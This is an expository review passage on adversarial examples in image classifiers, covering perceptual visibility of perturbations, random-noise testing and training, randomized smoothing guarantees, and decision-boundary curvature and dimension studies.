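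A perturbation of length 1 is very small. Spread over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each value by about two-thirds of one brightness level. In a separate test, 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. They detected a perturbation of this length 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They scored 97.4 per cent on occasional pairs of completely different pictures, which shows that they were paying attention.

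The neurons' responses therefore changed with perturbations that people could not see. This weakens the argument that the eye filters out such small changes, at least if human and monkey vision are alike in this respect. Perturbations with an average length of 4 could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. At a length of 10, responses averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories, although the perturbed pictures usually did not look like members of those categories.

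If the neurons' responses are nearly linear over short distances, they should show some asymmetry of this kind. The √d ratio would be 388 for pictures of this size, but a real neuron's ratio should be smaller because the eye blurs fine detail and the attacker's model is imperfect.

The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive to perturbations than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Guo and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile this sensitivity with people's apparently reliable vision. The brain may correct the disturbance by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage, or people may also be vulnerable to small perturbations that no one has yet been able to compute. In brain scans by Han and colleagues, activity patterns differed between kinds of perturbation while accuracy did not. This hints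 at a similar difference between neural response and perception, but the measured signals were weak.

### Equal size means equal in pixels

L2 length treats every pixel alike and ignores how the changes are arranged. The arrangement affects what people see, so a small perturbation can change what a picture shows while a much larger one can leave it the same. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) gives an example in which changing a single pixel turns a 6 into a 5 for a human reader, although the change is less than 1 per cent in L2 length.

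Shifting a stroke slightly can make a large L2 change without changing which digit people see. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels high moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. The change has an L2 length of √40, or about 6.3, more than three times that of the adversarial perturbations in the 2013 figure. Altering the 112 pixels allowed in the 2015 experiment would give a length of up to 10.6.

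| Change to an MNIST digit | L2 length | Likely effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes from black to white | 1 | Usually none, but it can close or open a loop |
| Adversarial perturbation from 2013 | about 1.8 | Digit stays readable |
| A stroke 20 pixels high moves by one pixel | 6.3 | None |
| 112 pixels change between black and white | 10.6 | Digit usually stays readable |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1, before clipping | about 28 | Digit is hard to read |

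Visibility also depends on where a change falls and how a person views it. Elsayed and colleagues note that people see less sharply away from the centre of their gaze, and that a small change can look larger in a dark part of a picture. The same file can therefore look different to someone sitting farther from the screen, even though its pixel distances are the same. Those distances also depend on whether the image is in colour. Changing one pixel from black to white has a length of 1 in a greyscale image but √3, or about 1.73, in a colour one, because three values change.

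Comparing two perturbations of the same L2 length is a fair test of the classifier, which receives only pixel values, but a person may find one more visible or more damaging to the picture than the other. The noise condition planned in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* would show whether people read noisy and adversarial images differently when the perturbations have the same length. To compare them at equal visibility, researchers would first have to measure how easily people notice each kind of perturbation.

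## What random noise can test, train and certify

The easiest way to check how stable a classifier is is to add random noise to its inputs. The check needs no search and no access to the network's weights, and a computer can repeat it thousands of times. But noise so rarely points towards the decision boundary that a fragile classifier can pass easily. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, call this the "paradox of apparent stability" and conclude that noise is inefficient for both finding and removing adversarial weaknesses. Their argument is strong for testing but weaker for training, and it mostly doesn't address a third use of noise, in which a vote over many noisy copies of an input replaces the network's single answer.

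### Two thousand tries per image

In experiments first released in 2023, Sutton and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into all 45 possible pairs and trained a small convolutional network on each pair. On average, the networks classified 94.1 per cent of test images correctly. For each of those images, the researchers computed the gradient once, moved the image in that direction and recorded the shortest step, up to a length of 5, that changed the network's answer. They found such a step for about 90 per cent of the images. (The paper's text gives 79.5 per cent, but the figures in its table average 89.8.) The average step length ranged from 0.35 for cats and dogs to 1.47 for cars and horses.

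They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to every vulnerable image, at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of its adversarial perturbation. An image counted as sensitive to noise if at least one of the 2,000 changed the classifier's answer. They ran the same test on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network that their attack fooled on 94.2 per cent of images.

| Noise length relative to the attack | Sensitive images, CIFAR-10 (range over 45 networks) | Sensitive images, ImageNet |
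|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.26% | almost none |
| 2 | 0 to 1.5% | almost none |
| 5 | 0.1 to 16.6% | almost none |
| 10 | 4.7 to 58.8% | 2.5% |

Thousands of random tries almost never changed the classifier's answer, while one computed step of the same length changed it for most images. Even for images counted as sensitive, a random perturbation usually left the answer unchanged. In two examples at ten times the length, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations changed the answer for a cat and 4 did so for an aeroplane.

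The longest noise nevertheless caused far more errors on CIFAR-10 than it would have if the boundary were flat and the attacks had found the true distance to it. In that case, 2,000 draws of noise ten times as long as the attack would produce at least one error on only about 3 images in 100,000. The most likely reason is that a single gradient step often overshoots the boundary. For the cat, an error rate of 83 in 2,000 would put a flat boundary at about a third of the recorded attack length, and a search with many steps might well have found an error there. A curved boundary could also explain part of the difference.

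### Two balls that overlap

The paper's mathematical model reproduces the paradox with a simple classifier. Each class fills a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and in the simplest version its images are spread evenly through the ball. The two centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier is a flat boundary halfway between them. With ε = 0.05, the two balls would overlap almost completely in a drawing.

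In high dimensions the classifier is accurate anyway, because nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any plane through its centre. Along the line that joins the centres, a random point typically lies within about 1/√d of the centre of its own ball, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Almost every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary and about 0.05 away from it. Sutton and colleagues prove three limits, given here for evenly spread images:

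share of points misclassified ≤ ½(1 − ε²)^(d/2)

share of points that no perturbation of length δ can move across ≤ ½(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(d/2)

chance that random noise of length up to δ causes an error ≤ (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(d/2)

At d = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, the first limit is 1.1 per cent. The second limit is also 1.1 per cent for perturbations of length 0.1, so at least 98.9 per cent of points have an adversarial perturbation of that length or less. Accuracy and vulnerability both result from the points gathering about 0.05 from the boundary. Adversarial perturbations are also universal in this model, because the direction that moves one point across the boundary works for every other point in its class.

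The third limit is much less informative for small images. For noise of length 2.5, which is 50 times the typical distance to the boundary, the limit is about 0.73 at d = 3,072, so the classifier could still get nearly three-quarters of noisy images wrong. At d = 150,528, the size of an ImageNet input, the limit is about 2 in 10 million.

The limit is loose, but a direct calculation gives the same contrast. In this model, a point's position and the noise along the line between the centres are both nearly normally distributed, so their variances add. Noise of length 2.5 causes errors about 15 per cent of the time at CIFAR-10 size and about 3 times in 10 trillion at ImageNet size. For noise of length 0.5, ten times the distance, the limit at CIFAR-10 size is 18 per cent, but the actual rate is about 0.7 per cent.

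The paradox disappears if the classes have no gap between them. In a second model, each class fills half a ball and the two halves touch along their flat faces. Noise of length 1 then changes about a quarter of the answers, however high the dimension is. This agrees with the √d law, because typical points in this model lie only about 1/√d from the boundary, so the noise is about √d times as long as that distance. Sutton and colleagues conclude that a margin between the images and the boundary hides the weakness. At ImageNet size, a margin of 0.05 protects against almost all random noise but not against an attacker.

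### What a passed test establishes

If a classifier correctly labels all 2,000 noisy copies of an image, we can be 95 per cent confident that such noise causes errors less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If the boundary is flat, the formula used by Ford and colleagues puts it at least 2.97σ from the image. That distance is about 1/19 of the length of the noise for a CIFAR-10 image and 1/131 for an ImageNet photograph. A million correct answers would raise the minimum distance only to about 4.5σ.

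If the boundary is not flat, passing the test doesn't guarantee any minimum distance from the clean image to the nearest error, because an error could lie right beside the image in a region too small for noise to hit. Passing is still useful if the concern is a grainy camera sensor, since the test measures robustness to that kind of disturbance. A failed test is more informative about attacks, because on the networks that Ford and colleagues measured, a noticeable error rate in noise usually meant that an adversarial example was close to the clean image.

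### Training on noise

If random noise rarely points in the harmful directions, training on it should do little to protect a classifier against them. A 2014 control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supported this, but Ford and colleagues found that training on noise did help, though less than adversarial training. The results of two later experiments differ more sharply.

Sutton and colleagues retrained their networks, adding new noise to every image on every pass. The table shows their results averaged over nine pairs of classes, for noise drawn evenly from a ball. Noise of similar length drawn from a cube gave similar results.

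| Radius of the training noise | Per-pixel size | Test accuracy | Vulnerable to an attack of length 5 or less | Average length of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | 0.06 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Noise training did not reduce the share of vulnerable images, and the heavier noise lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. The mildest noise seems to have made attacks shorter. That may be an effect of the measurement, because a one-step attack depends on a single gradient, and noise training may have made that gradient point more accurately toward the boundary. The small increase in attack length at the heaviest noise is also doubtful. As Sutton and colleagues point out, a less accurate network misclassifies the images closest to the boundary, and the average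 excludes misclassified images.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a large benefit from training with random noise on a task they had designed. Their classifier, a ResNet-34, had to decide whether a curve in a 60 by 60 greyscale image crosses itself. A program drew the curves and computed the correct labels, so the network could train on more than 66 million images without repeats. It classified 98.75 per cent of new images correctly, but PGD perturbations of L2 length 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86 per cent. Training on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84 per cent.

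Attacks on the ordinary network worked on almost any curve, including ones with a large, obvious loop. The attacks that still worked on the noise-trained network were mainly on curves that nearly touch themselves or barely cross, which people also find difficult. Kindermans and Staats could check that these curves were borderline without asking anyone, because their program could gradually alter a curve until its correct label changed.

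The flat-boundary formula explains the improvement better than their suggestion that noise enlarges the set of images on which training defines the answer, so that small adversarial perturbations no longer leave it. That suggestion cannot be literally right, because noise with σ = 0.08 has a length of about 4.8 in these images, so training practically never shows the network an image only 0.15 from a clean one. But a length of 0.15 is 1.88σ, and a flat boundary at that distance produces errors on 3 per cent of noisy copies. A network that learns to make fewer errors than that must move the boundary farther away, even if it sees practically no images that close to a clean one.

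The same arithmetic largely reconciles the two experiments. With the mildest noise Sutton and colleagues used, an error rate of 3 per cent would put a flat boundary only about 0.11 from the image. Their measure could not detect such a small gain, because it counted an image as vulnerable if an attack of any length up to 5 succeeded. With the heaviest noise, the same error rate would guarantee a distance of about 1.1, but those networks misclassified 15 per cent of clean images and presumably did worse on noisy ones.

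| | Sutton and colleagues | Kindermans and Staats |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Photographs from two classes | Computer-drawn curves |
| Training images | 10,000, each used 100 times | 66 million, each used once |
| Per-pixel size of the training noise | 0.06 to 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Attack | One gradient step, any length up to 5 | PGD with 100 steps, length 0.15 |

The amount of data probably matters too. Without any noise, Kindermans and Staats' network reached only 89.35 per cent accuracy after training on about 33,000 curves, and learning to classify noisy images accurately takes even more examples. Neither experiment varied the amount of data during noise training, so this part of the explanation is still a guess.

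Kindermans and Staats also doubt that noise training scales. They doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels, which doubles the L2 length of a perturbation with the same per-pixel size. On these larger images, the noise-trained network was 88.52 per cent accurate under attacks of length 0.30, compared with 92.84 per cent at the equivalent length on the smaller images. They expect noise training to help less on ImageNet, which has far fewer images than their task and many images with more than one reasonable label.

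### Adding noise when the classifier is in use

A defender can also add noise to each image just before classifying it, which seems effective against the smallest adversarial perturbations. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero with the smallest perturbations they could compute. Adding noise to the perturbed images, or compressing them, restored accuracy to about 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on ImageNet, not far below the 93.6 and 76.1 per cent on clean images.

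The recovery depended on the attacker stopping as soon as the image crossed the boundary. Just beyond a flat boundary, half of all random perturbations move the image back across it. If the attacker pushes the image 2σ further, only about 2 per cent do, and 2σ is very small compared with the length of the noise. When Dziedzic and Krishnan designed the attack to account for the noise, the protection almost vanished unless the network had also been trained with noise. They found that the type of disturbance hardly mattered, and that images computed to survive one type often survived the others.

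### A guarantee from a vote

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier on top of the original network by classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how far an attacker must move an image to change that answer. Two other groups had already proved weaker guarantees.

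Suppose there are two classes and the network assigns a share p of the noisy copies to class A, where p is more than half. The attacker moves the image by a perturbation of length t, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The share assigned to A falls most if the wrong answers lie where the move adds the most probability, which is farthest along the direction of the perturbation. The worst possible network therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, with every wrong answer on the far side.

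Since the wrong answers had a probability of 1 − p before the move, this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move it is closer by t, so the share of votes for A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ)

This stays above one half as long as

t < σΦ⁻¹(p)

No perturbation shorter than that can change the majority, whatever the network. If σ = 0.25 and the network labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies "cat", the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the vote for "cat" to 87 per cent at worst, and one of length 0.58 could reduce it to an even split. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

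Ford and colleagues used the same formula, with 1 − μ in place of p, to estimate an ordinary network's distance to the nearest error. For such a network, the formula holds only if the boundary is flat. For the vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, so any other shape gives at least as much protection.

A vote can offer this guarantee because it changes gradually as the image changes. With σ = 0.25, the clouds of noisy copies around two images 0.1 apart overlap so much that no label's share can differ between them by more than about 16 percentage points. A single answer from the network has no such limit and can differ between two nearly identical images. A noise test will miss a small pocket of errors close to the clean image, and the network will still fail there. The vote doesn't detect the pocket either, but so few noisy copies land in it that it cannot change the majority.

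Sutton and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension just to find one harmful perturbation. That is a fair criticism of using noise to search the original network for weaknesses. But smoothing only has to estimate the vote, not find a harmful perturbation, and the accuracy of that estimate does not depend on the dimension.

Sampling does limit how large a radius the method can certify. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that the true share is at least 99.993 per cent, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten million copies would extend it only to 4.8σ. A larger radius therefore requires heavier noise, and the network must be able to classify images in that noise. On ImageNet, the best noise level for each radius gave these results in 2019:

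| Guaranteed L2 radius | σ | Typical length of the noise | Correct and guaranteed | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 194 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 194 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 388 | 12% | 44% |

To guarantee a radius of 0.5, the method needed noise almost 200 times that length. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread over a whole photograph changes each value by about a third of one brightness level, so the guarantee covers only very faint changes when they are spread out. It covers larger changes to individual values when the perturbation is concentrated in fewer of them. For example, a perturbation of length 1 can change 100 pixel values by about 25 levels each.

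The radius does not depend directly on dimension, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate heavier noise before the object disappears, because a viewer can average over more pixels. Noise of σ = 1 at 224 by 224 pixels leaves about as much of the picture intact as σ = 0.25 does at 56 by 56. The possible radius therefore grows with the resolution while its per-pixel size stays the same, so it need not be less valuable for larger images.

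The original network still has to recognise noisy images, so smoothing normally goes together with noise training. Later systems have passed the noisy copies through a denoising network before classifying them. The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, so smoothing can certify a wrong one.

### Between the average and the worst case

Many uses of a classifier require a standard between a noise test and a guarantee against every perturbation. Probabilistic robustness, the subject of Zhao's survey, limits the share of perturbations that may cause errors, and it becomes stricter as that limit is lowered. An engineer could require, for example, that no more than one perturbation in a million cause an error.

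In high dimensions, such a requirement is far from a worst-case guarantee. If a CIFAR-10 classifier has a flat boundary at distance r, it satisfies the one-in-a-million rule for noise almost 12 times as long as r. To limit the permitted noise to twice r, the engineer would have to allow no more than one error in about 10¹⁶⁸ draws. A stricter rule moves the measure towards the worst case, but no test could draw enough samples to get near it.

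The probability also depends on which perturbations are sampled. Uniform noise in every pixel is the easiest case for the classifier. Sampling shifts, blurs or lighting changes instead would give a different probability, and often a more relevant one.

### Robust classifiers in 2026

The usual test for CIFAR-10 classifiers is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255. The whole perturbation then has an L2 length of at most 1.74. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier accuracy under this test was 73.71 per cent, for a network without extra processing after training. That network was 93.68 per cent accurate on clean images and had trained adversarially with 500 million computer-generated images.

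Their own system added Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.18 to every image during training and use, then applied a filter that smooths each pixel towards similar neighbours without blurring edges. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 74.32 per cent with a tenth as many generated pictures, and 90.12 per cent on clean images. They rank it second on the RobustBench leaderboard under AutoAttack.

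The new system's lead over the earlier network is uncertain. A system that adds fresh noise each time gives an attacker unreliable gradients, so a fair test has to average over many draws of the noise. Under a version of AutoAttack that does this, the new system scored 73.00 per cent, slightly below the earlier network, which used no noise. Stalder and colleagues cite an estimate that people would score around 90 per cent under such attacks. Their saving in training computation is more convincing. They estimate that their systems needed 15 to 50 per cent of the computation that others used to reach the same accuracy.

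They also tested smaller CIFAR-10 networks against noise and attacks. The Gaussian noise had a σ of about 0.17 and a length of about 9.6, almost 19 times the length of the L2 attack's perturbation.

| Small network | Clean images | Gaussian noise, length 9.6 | Attack, length 0.51 | Attack, maximum change 0.03 | Same limit, averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5% | 31.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
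| Noise in training and in use | 68.5% | 61.3% | 49.6% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial training | 71.0% | 57.5% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 40.3% |
| Best mix of noise and filter | 67.4% | 60.5% | 65.1% | 47.3% | 30.8% |

The ordinary network still shows the asymmetry reported in 2013. Its accuracy was 31.9 per cent under noise 19 times as long as the attack, and almost zero under the attack itself. Even the mildest noise in the study was more than three times as long as the attack, so the study does not compare them at equal length. Sutton and colleagues made that comparison on ImageNet, where noise of the same length as the attack changed almost no answers in 2,000 tries per image.

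The second row shows that noise can provide real protection on photographs, contrary to what Sutton and colleagues found. The attack length of 0.51 is about 2.9σ for the noise used, which is again in the range where accuracy in noise should move the boundary farther from the image. Part of the gain is illusory, though, since accuracy fell from 25.5 to 12.0 per cent when the attack averaged over the noise. Averaging does not explain the whole drop, because that attack also took more steps and lowered the adversarially trained network's score from 48.1 to 40.3 per cent. The L2 attack did not average over the noise, so the 49.6 per cent is probably too high.

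## How much of image space lies close to another class

Szegedy and colleagues guessed in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in pockets that are too rare for random noise to hit but close to almost every image. Tanay and Griffin objected that this didn't explain why a network should have such pockets. Other researchers set out to measure the regions of image space that networks misclassify.

### Noise around an adversarial image

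If the pockets were small in every direction, a little random noise should move an adversarial image out of its pocket. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this on a linear classifier and a convolutional network for MNIST, and on OverFeat, a large convolutional network for ImageNet. They computed 125 adversarial images for each classifier. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation, and at each level they added noise 100 times to each adversarial image and to its original.

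Noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbations to remove the adversarial labels completely, especially on ImageNet, so the adversarial images were not isolated points. The original images withstood much more noise, however, and Tabacof and Valle concluded that adversarial regions are less well behaved than the regions around correctly labelled images.

A flat boundary would produce both results. An attack stops just beyond the boundary, so the adversarial image is much closer to it than the original is. Suppose the attack overshoots by 1 per cent of the perturbation's length. OverFeat's input has 146,523 values, so random noise of the same length as the perturbation typically moves the image only 0.26 per cent of that length towards or away from the boundary. Such noise would restore the correct label in about 6 draws out of 100,000, and noise four times as long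 would restore it in about 17 per cent of draws. The lower stability of adversarial images may therefore reflect where the attack stopped rather than the shape of the region.

Like other noise tests, the experiment rules out only error regions that are small in most directions. Noise moves an image very little along any one direction, so an error region shaped like a thin slab would also produce this result.

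### Counting perpendicular directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perturbations, all at right angles to one another, could fool a network on the same image. For a flat boundary at distance r, the count follows from a short calculation. Let n be the direction straight towards the boundary, and allow perturbations up to length L. Each successful perturbation needs a component of at least r along n, which is a share r/L of the maximum length. For perpendicular directions, the squares of these shares cannot add up to more than 1, so

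number of perpendicular adversarial directions ≤ (L/r)²

An attacker who can use a perturbation five times the minimum length can have 25 such directions, provided the image has at least 25 pixel values. Each direction has a component of one fifth along the same direction n, so they are not 25 separate weaknesses.

With L = 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 adversarial directions per MNIST digit for a small fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99 per cent of the time and the deeper one 89 per cent. (At a flat boundary, this works if the weights are positive, because the pushes towards the boundary then add up.) Convolutional networks had about 15 directions on average, of which only two transferred.

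They also looked for the best perturbation at right angles to the gradient, using a network with a smooth activation function. That perturbation did not fool the network, as expected if the boundary is flat and n is the only direction that matters.

The count of 44 is doubtful, though. For a similar network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance to the boundary of 1.64, which would allow only nine directions if the boundary were flat. The distance varies between digits, which explains some of the excess, since a digit only 0.35 from the boundary would have about 200 directions. But in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that Tramèr and colleagues had mistakenly clipped the perturbed pixels to the range from 0 to 1, which changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 digits, no pair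 of clipped perturbations was still exactly perpendicular.

### Fifty directions for each of 100 photographs

Paiton and colleagues built both requirements into the search itself:

1. Find the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image while every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
2. Find the shortest one that does the same and is perpendicular to the first.
3. Continue, keeping each new perturbation perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.

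The experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two network designs, a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet. One copy of each network had ordinary training and the other adversarial training. As with other attacks, the lengths are upper estimates.

The search found all 50 directions for every image. The table, calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report, shows how many of the 100 images had an error within a given L2 length along the first, second, fifth and tenth directions.

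| Direction | Ordinary network, within 0.1 | Ordinary network, within 0.25 | Adversarially trained, within 0.5 | Adversarially trained, within 1 | Adversarially trained, within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46 | 98 | 28 | 60 | 97 |
| Second | 34 | 95 | 7 | 40 | 94 |
| Fifth | 17 | 92 | 4 | 28 | 85 |
| Tenth | 12 | 89 | 4 | 19 | 81 |

The distance to the nearest error grows slowly from one perpendicular direction to the next. For the ordinary network, every image had errors in ten mutually perpendicular directions within a distance of 0.5, or 0.009 per pixel. The perturbations that fooled this network were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network became noticeable at around the twentieth.

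Perfectly flat boundaries could not give this result. If the first perturbation points along n, any perturbation perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so nine flat boundaries would give at most nine directions. But in the ordinary network, 89 images had a tenth direction within 0.25, and 54 had no error within 0.1. At least 43 images were in both groups, and their tenth direction was less than 2.5 times as long as their first.

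The boundary must therefore bend towards the image in some directions. If it curved evenly, like part of a circle, its radius would have to be about 3.6r for a perpendicular direction to meet it at 2.5r. The theorem behind the √d law requires a radius hundreds of times r. An imprecise search could weaken this argument, because later perturbations could use whatever part of n the first one missed. The search would have to be quite imprecise, though, because if the first perturbation were within 1 per cent of the minimum length, so little of n would be left that a second one could not reach the same flat boundary within 7r.

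Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions inside each subspace and found that the distances to the boundary rose smoothly as they added dimensions. They counted a crossing only if every pixel stayed within its limits. In the ordinary network, as few as 40 per cent of the directions could have met this condition. The rest may have pointed away from the boundary or met it only after pushing a nearly black or white pixel out of range. So the evidence that the boundary is close "throughout" the subspace covers perhaps half of it. On MNIST, where most pixels start at a limit, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95 per cent of the digits.

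The nearby errors also belonged to several classes. Adversarial training spread them more evenly over the wrong labels for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 and six in the WideResNet.

### A boundary that bends both ways

At any point, a boundary in d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular sideways directions. Paiton and colleagues count a curvature as positive if the boundary bends towards the image in that direction and negative if it bends away. They measured the curvatures at ten boundary points for each of 50 images, using networks with smooth activation functions because the calculation needs second derivatives.

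Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. These were much larger inside the subspaces found by the adversarial search than inside random ones. The average curvature was usually negative in ordinary networks. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, and the type of training mattered more to its curvature than the network's design or accuracy.

These measurements help explain how a boundary can be close in many chosen directions but far away in almost every random one. Very little random noise falls in the chosen directions. A subspace of 50 dimensions captures only about 13 per cent of the length of a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image. Curvature also affects noise and attacks differently. When noise moves the image a distance s sideways, the boundary comes closer by roughly

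½ s² × average principal curvature

and the positive and negative curvatures largely cancel. A search can instead pick the few directions in which the boundary bends most sharply towards the image.

The cancellation matters because the small share of noise in the subspace would not be enough to keep noisy images correctly classified. In one example from Ford and colleagues, noise around a CIFAR-10 image had a length of 2.8, and the nearest error they found was 0.12 from the image. If that image had a subspace like the ones Paiton and colleagues found, the part of the noise inside it would have a length of about 0.36, three times the distance to the error. Yet the network misclassified only 1.7 per cent of the noisy copies. Presumably the boundary recedes as noise moves the image through the other 3,022 dimensions, which is consistent with a negative average curvature.

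The picture of a flat boundary therefore remains accurate in the random subspaces that Fawzi and colleagues and Godfrey and colleagues searched, where the curvature is low. For a CIFAR-10 image, the √d law puts the boundary about 7.8r away in a random subspace of 50 dimensions, compared with r in the best direction. Godfrey and colleagues found that attacks became much less successful only when the random subspace had fewer than about a tenth of the dimensions. The new measurements contradict only the stronger idea that the boundary is flat in every direction.

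Some earlier curvature measurements may also need correcting. Paiton and colleagues tried two published formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known exactly, and both gave wrong values. In the worst case, one was off by a factor of more than a million. These errors do not affect the tests of the √d law, which measured distances.

### All the images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study whole class regions instead of the neighbourhoods of single images. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90 per cent. Most of these images look nothing like photographs.

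To collect samples, they started with random static, with each pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They then changed the pixels step by step along the gradient that raises the probability of a class such as "cat", clipping values to stay in that range, and stopped once the probability passed 90 per cent. They repeated this up to a million times per class and estimated the dimension of the resulting set in two ways.

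The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances of the samples along their d principal directions, it is

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

This equals d if all the variances are equal, and 1 if the samples vary in only one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates a set's dimension by comparing the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The more dimensions the set has, the closer the two distances are. The second neighbour is typically 3.5 per cent farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14 per cent farther in 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so the figures for class regions are lower limits.

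| Network and image format | Pixel values | Participation ratio, class region | Participation ratio, real photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, class region | Two-neighbour estimate, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
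| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a written description instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined a description's region as all images that score at least 0.6 against it. This threshold is strict, since a real photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple description and white noise about 0.25. The samples that reached it looked like noise. A meaningless string of letters gave a region of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", so the high dimension does not depend on the description being meaningful.

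Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because the region of images a network classifies as cats has more dimensions than the region people would. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts exponentially more images as cats than people do. They reason that a region with 3,060 of image space's 3,072 dimensions fills so much of the space that every photograph of something else must lie close to it.

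### Does a high dimension make a region close?

They illustrate the argument with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random in image space. It extends in k of the d dimensions and has no thickness in the others. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6, and the ellipsoid cannot make up any of it there. The second term is the remaining gap in the other k dimensions.

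With d = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, a random image is about 22.6 from an ellipsoid of 20 dimensions. In simulations, the squared distance to a full-dimensional ellipsoid was about 50, a distance of about 7.1. (The formula gives about 3.3, because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball and so underestimates the effect of its short radii.)

The distance falls this far only because the radii are long. If the ellipsoid kept all 3,072 dimensions but every radius were 1, a random image would still be 21.6 away. The two measures of dimension, the participation ratio and the two-neighbour estimate, do not depend on the region's size. Both would stay the same if every sample moved 100 times closer to the average.

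Even with long radii, the model does not explain the actual distances. It puts random images about 7 from the region, whereas Paiton and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassifies some image within 0.25 of nearly every photograph.

A classifier can also have full-dimensional class regions and a distant boundary. For example, each class region of Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for black and white half-images is everything on one side of a plane, so it has all 10,000 dimensions. The set of pictures that people recognise as cats also has full dimension, because a faint change to any pixel leaves the cat recognisable. The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes only how photographs vary, not the full range of pictures that people would recognise.

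A participation ratio of 3,060 means that the variances along the 3,072 directions typically differ from their average by about 6 per cent, not that 12 dimensions are missing. Even a million images of pure static would give only about 3,063, because the variances measured in a finite sample are never exactly equal.

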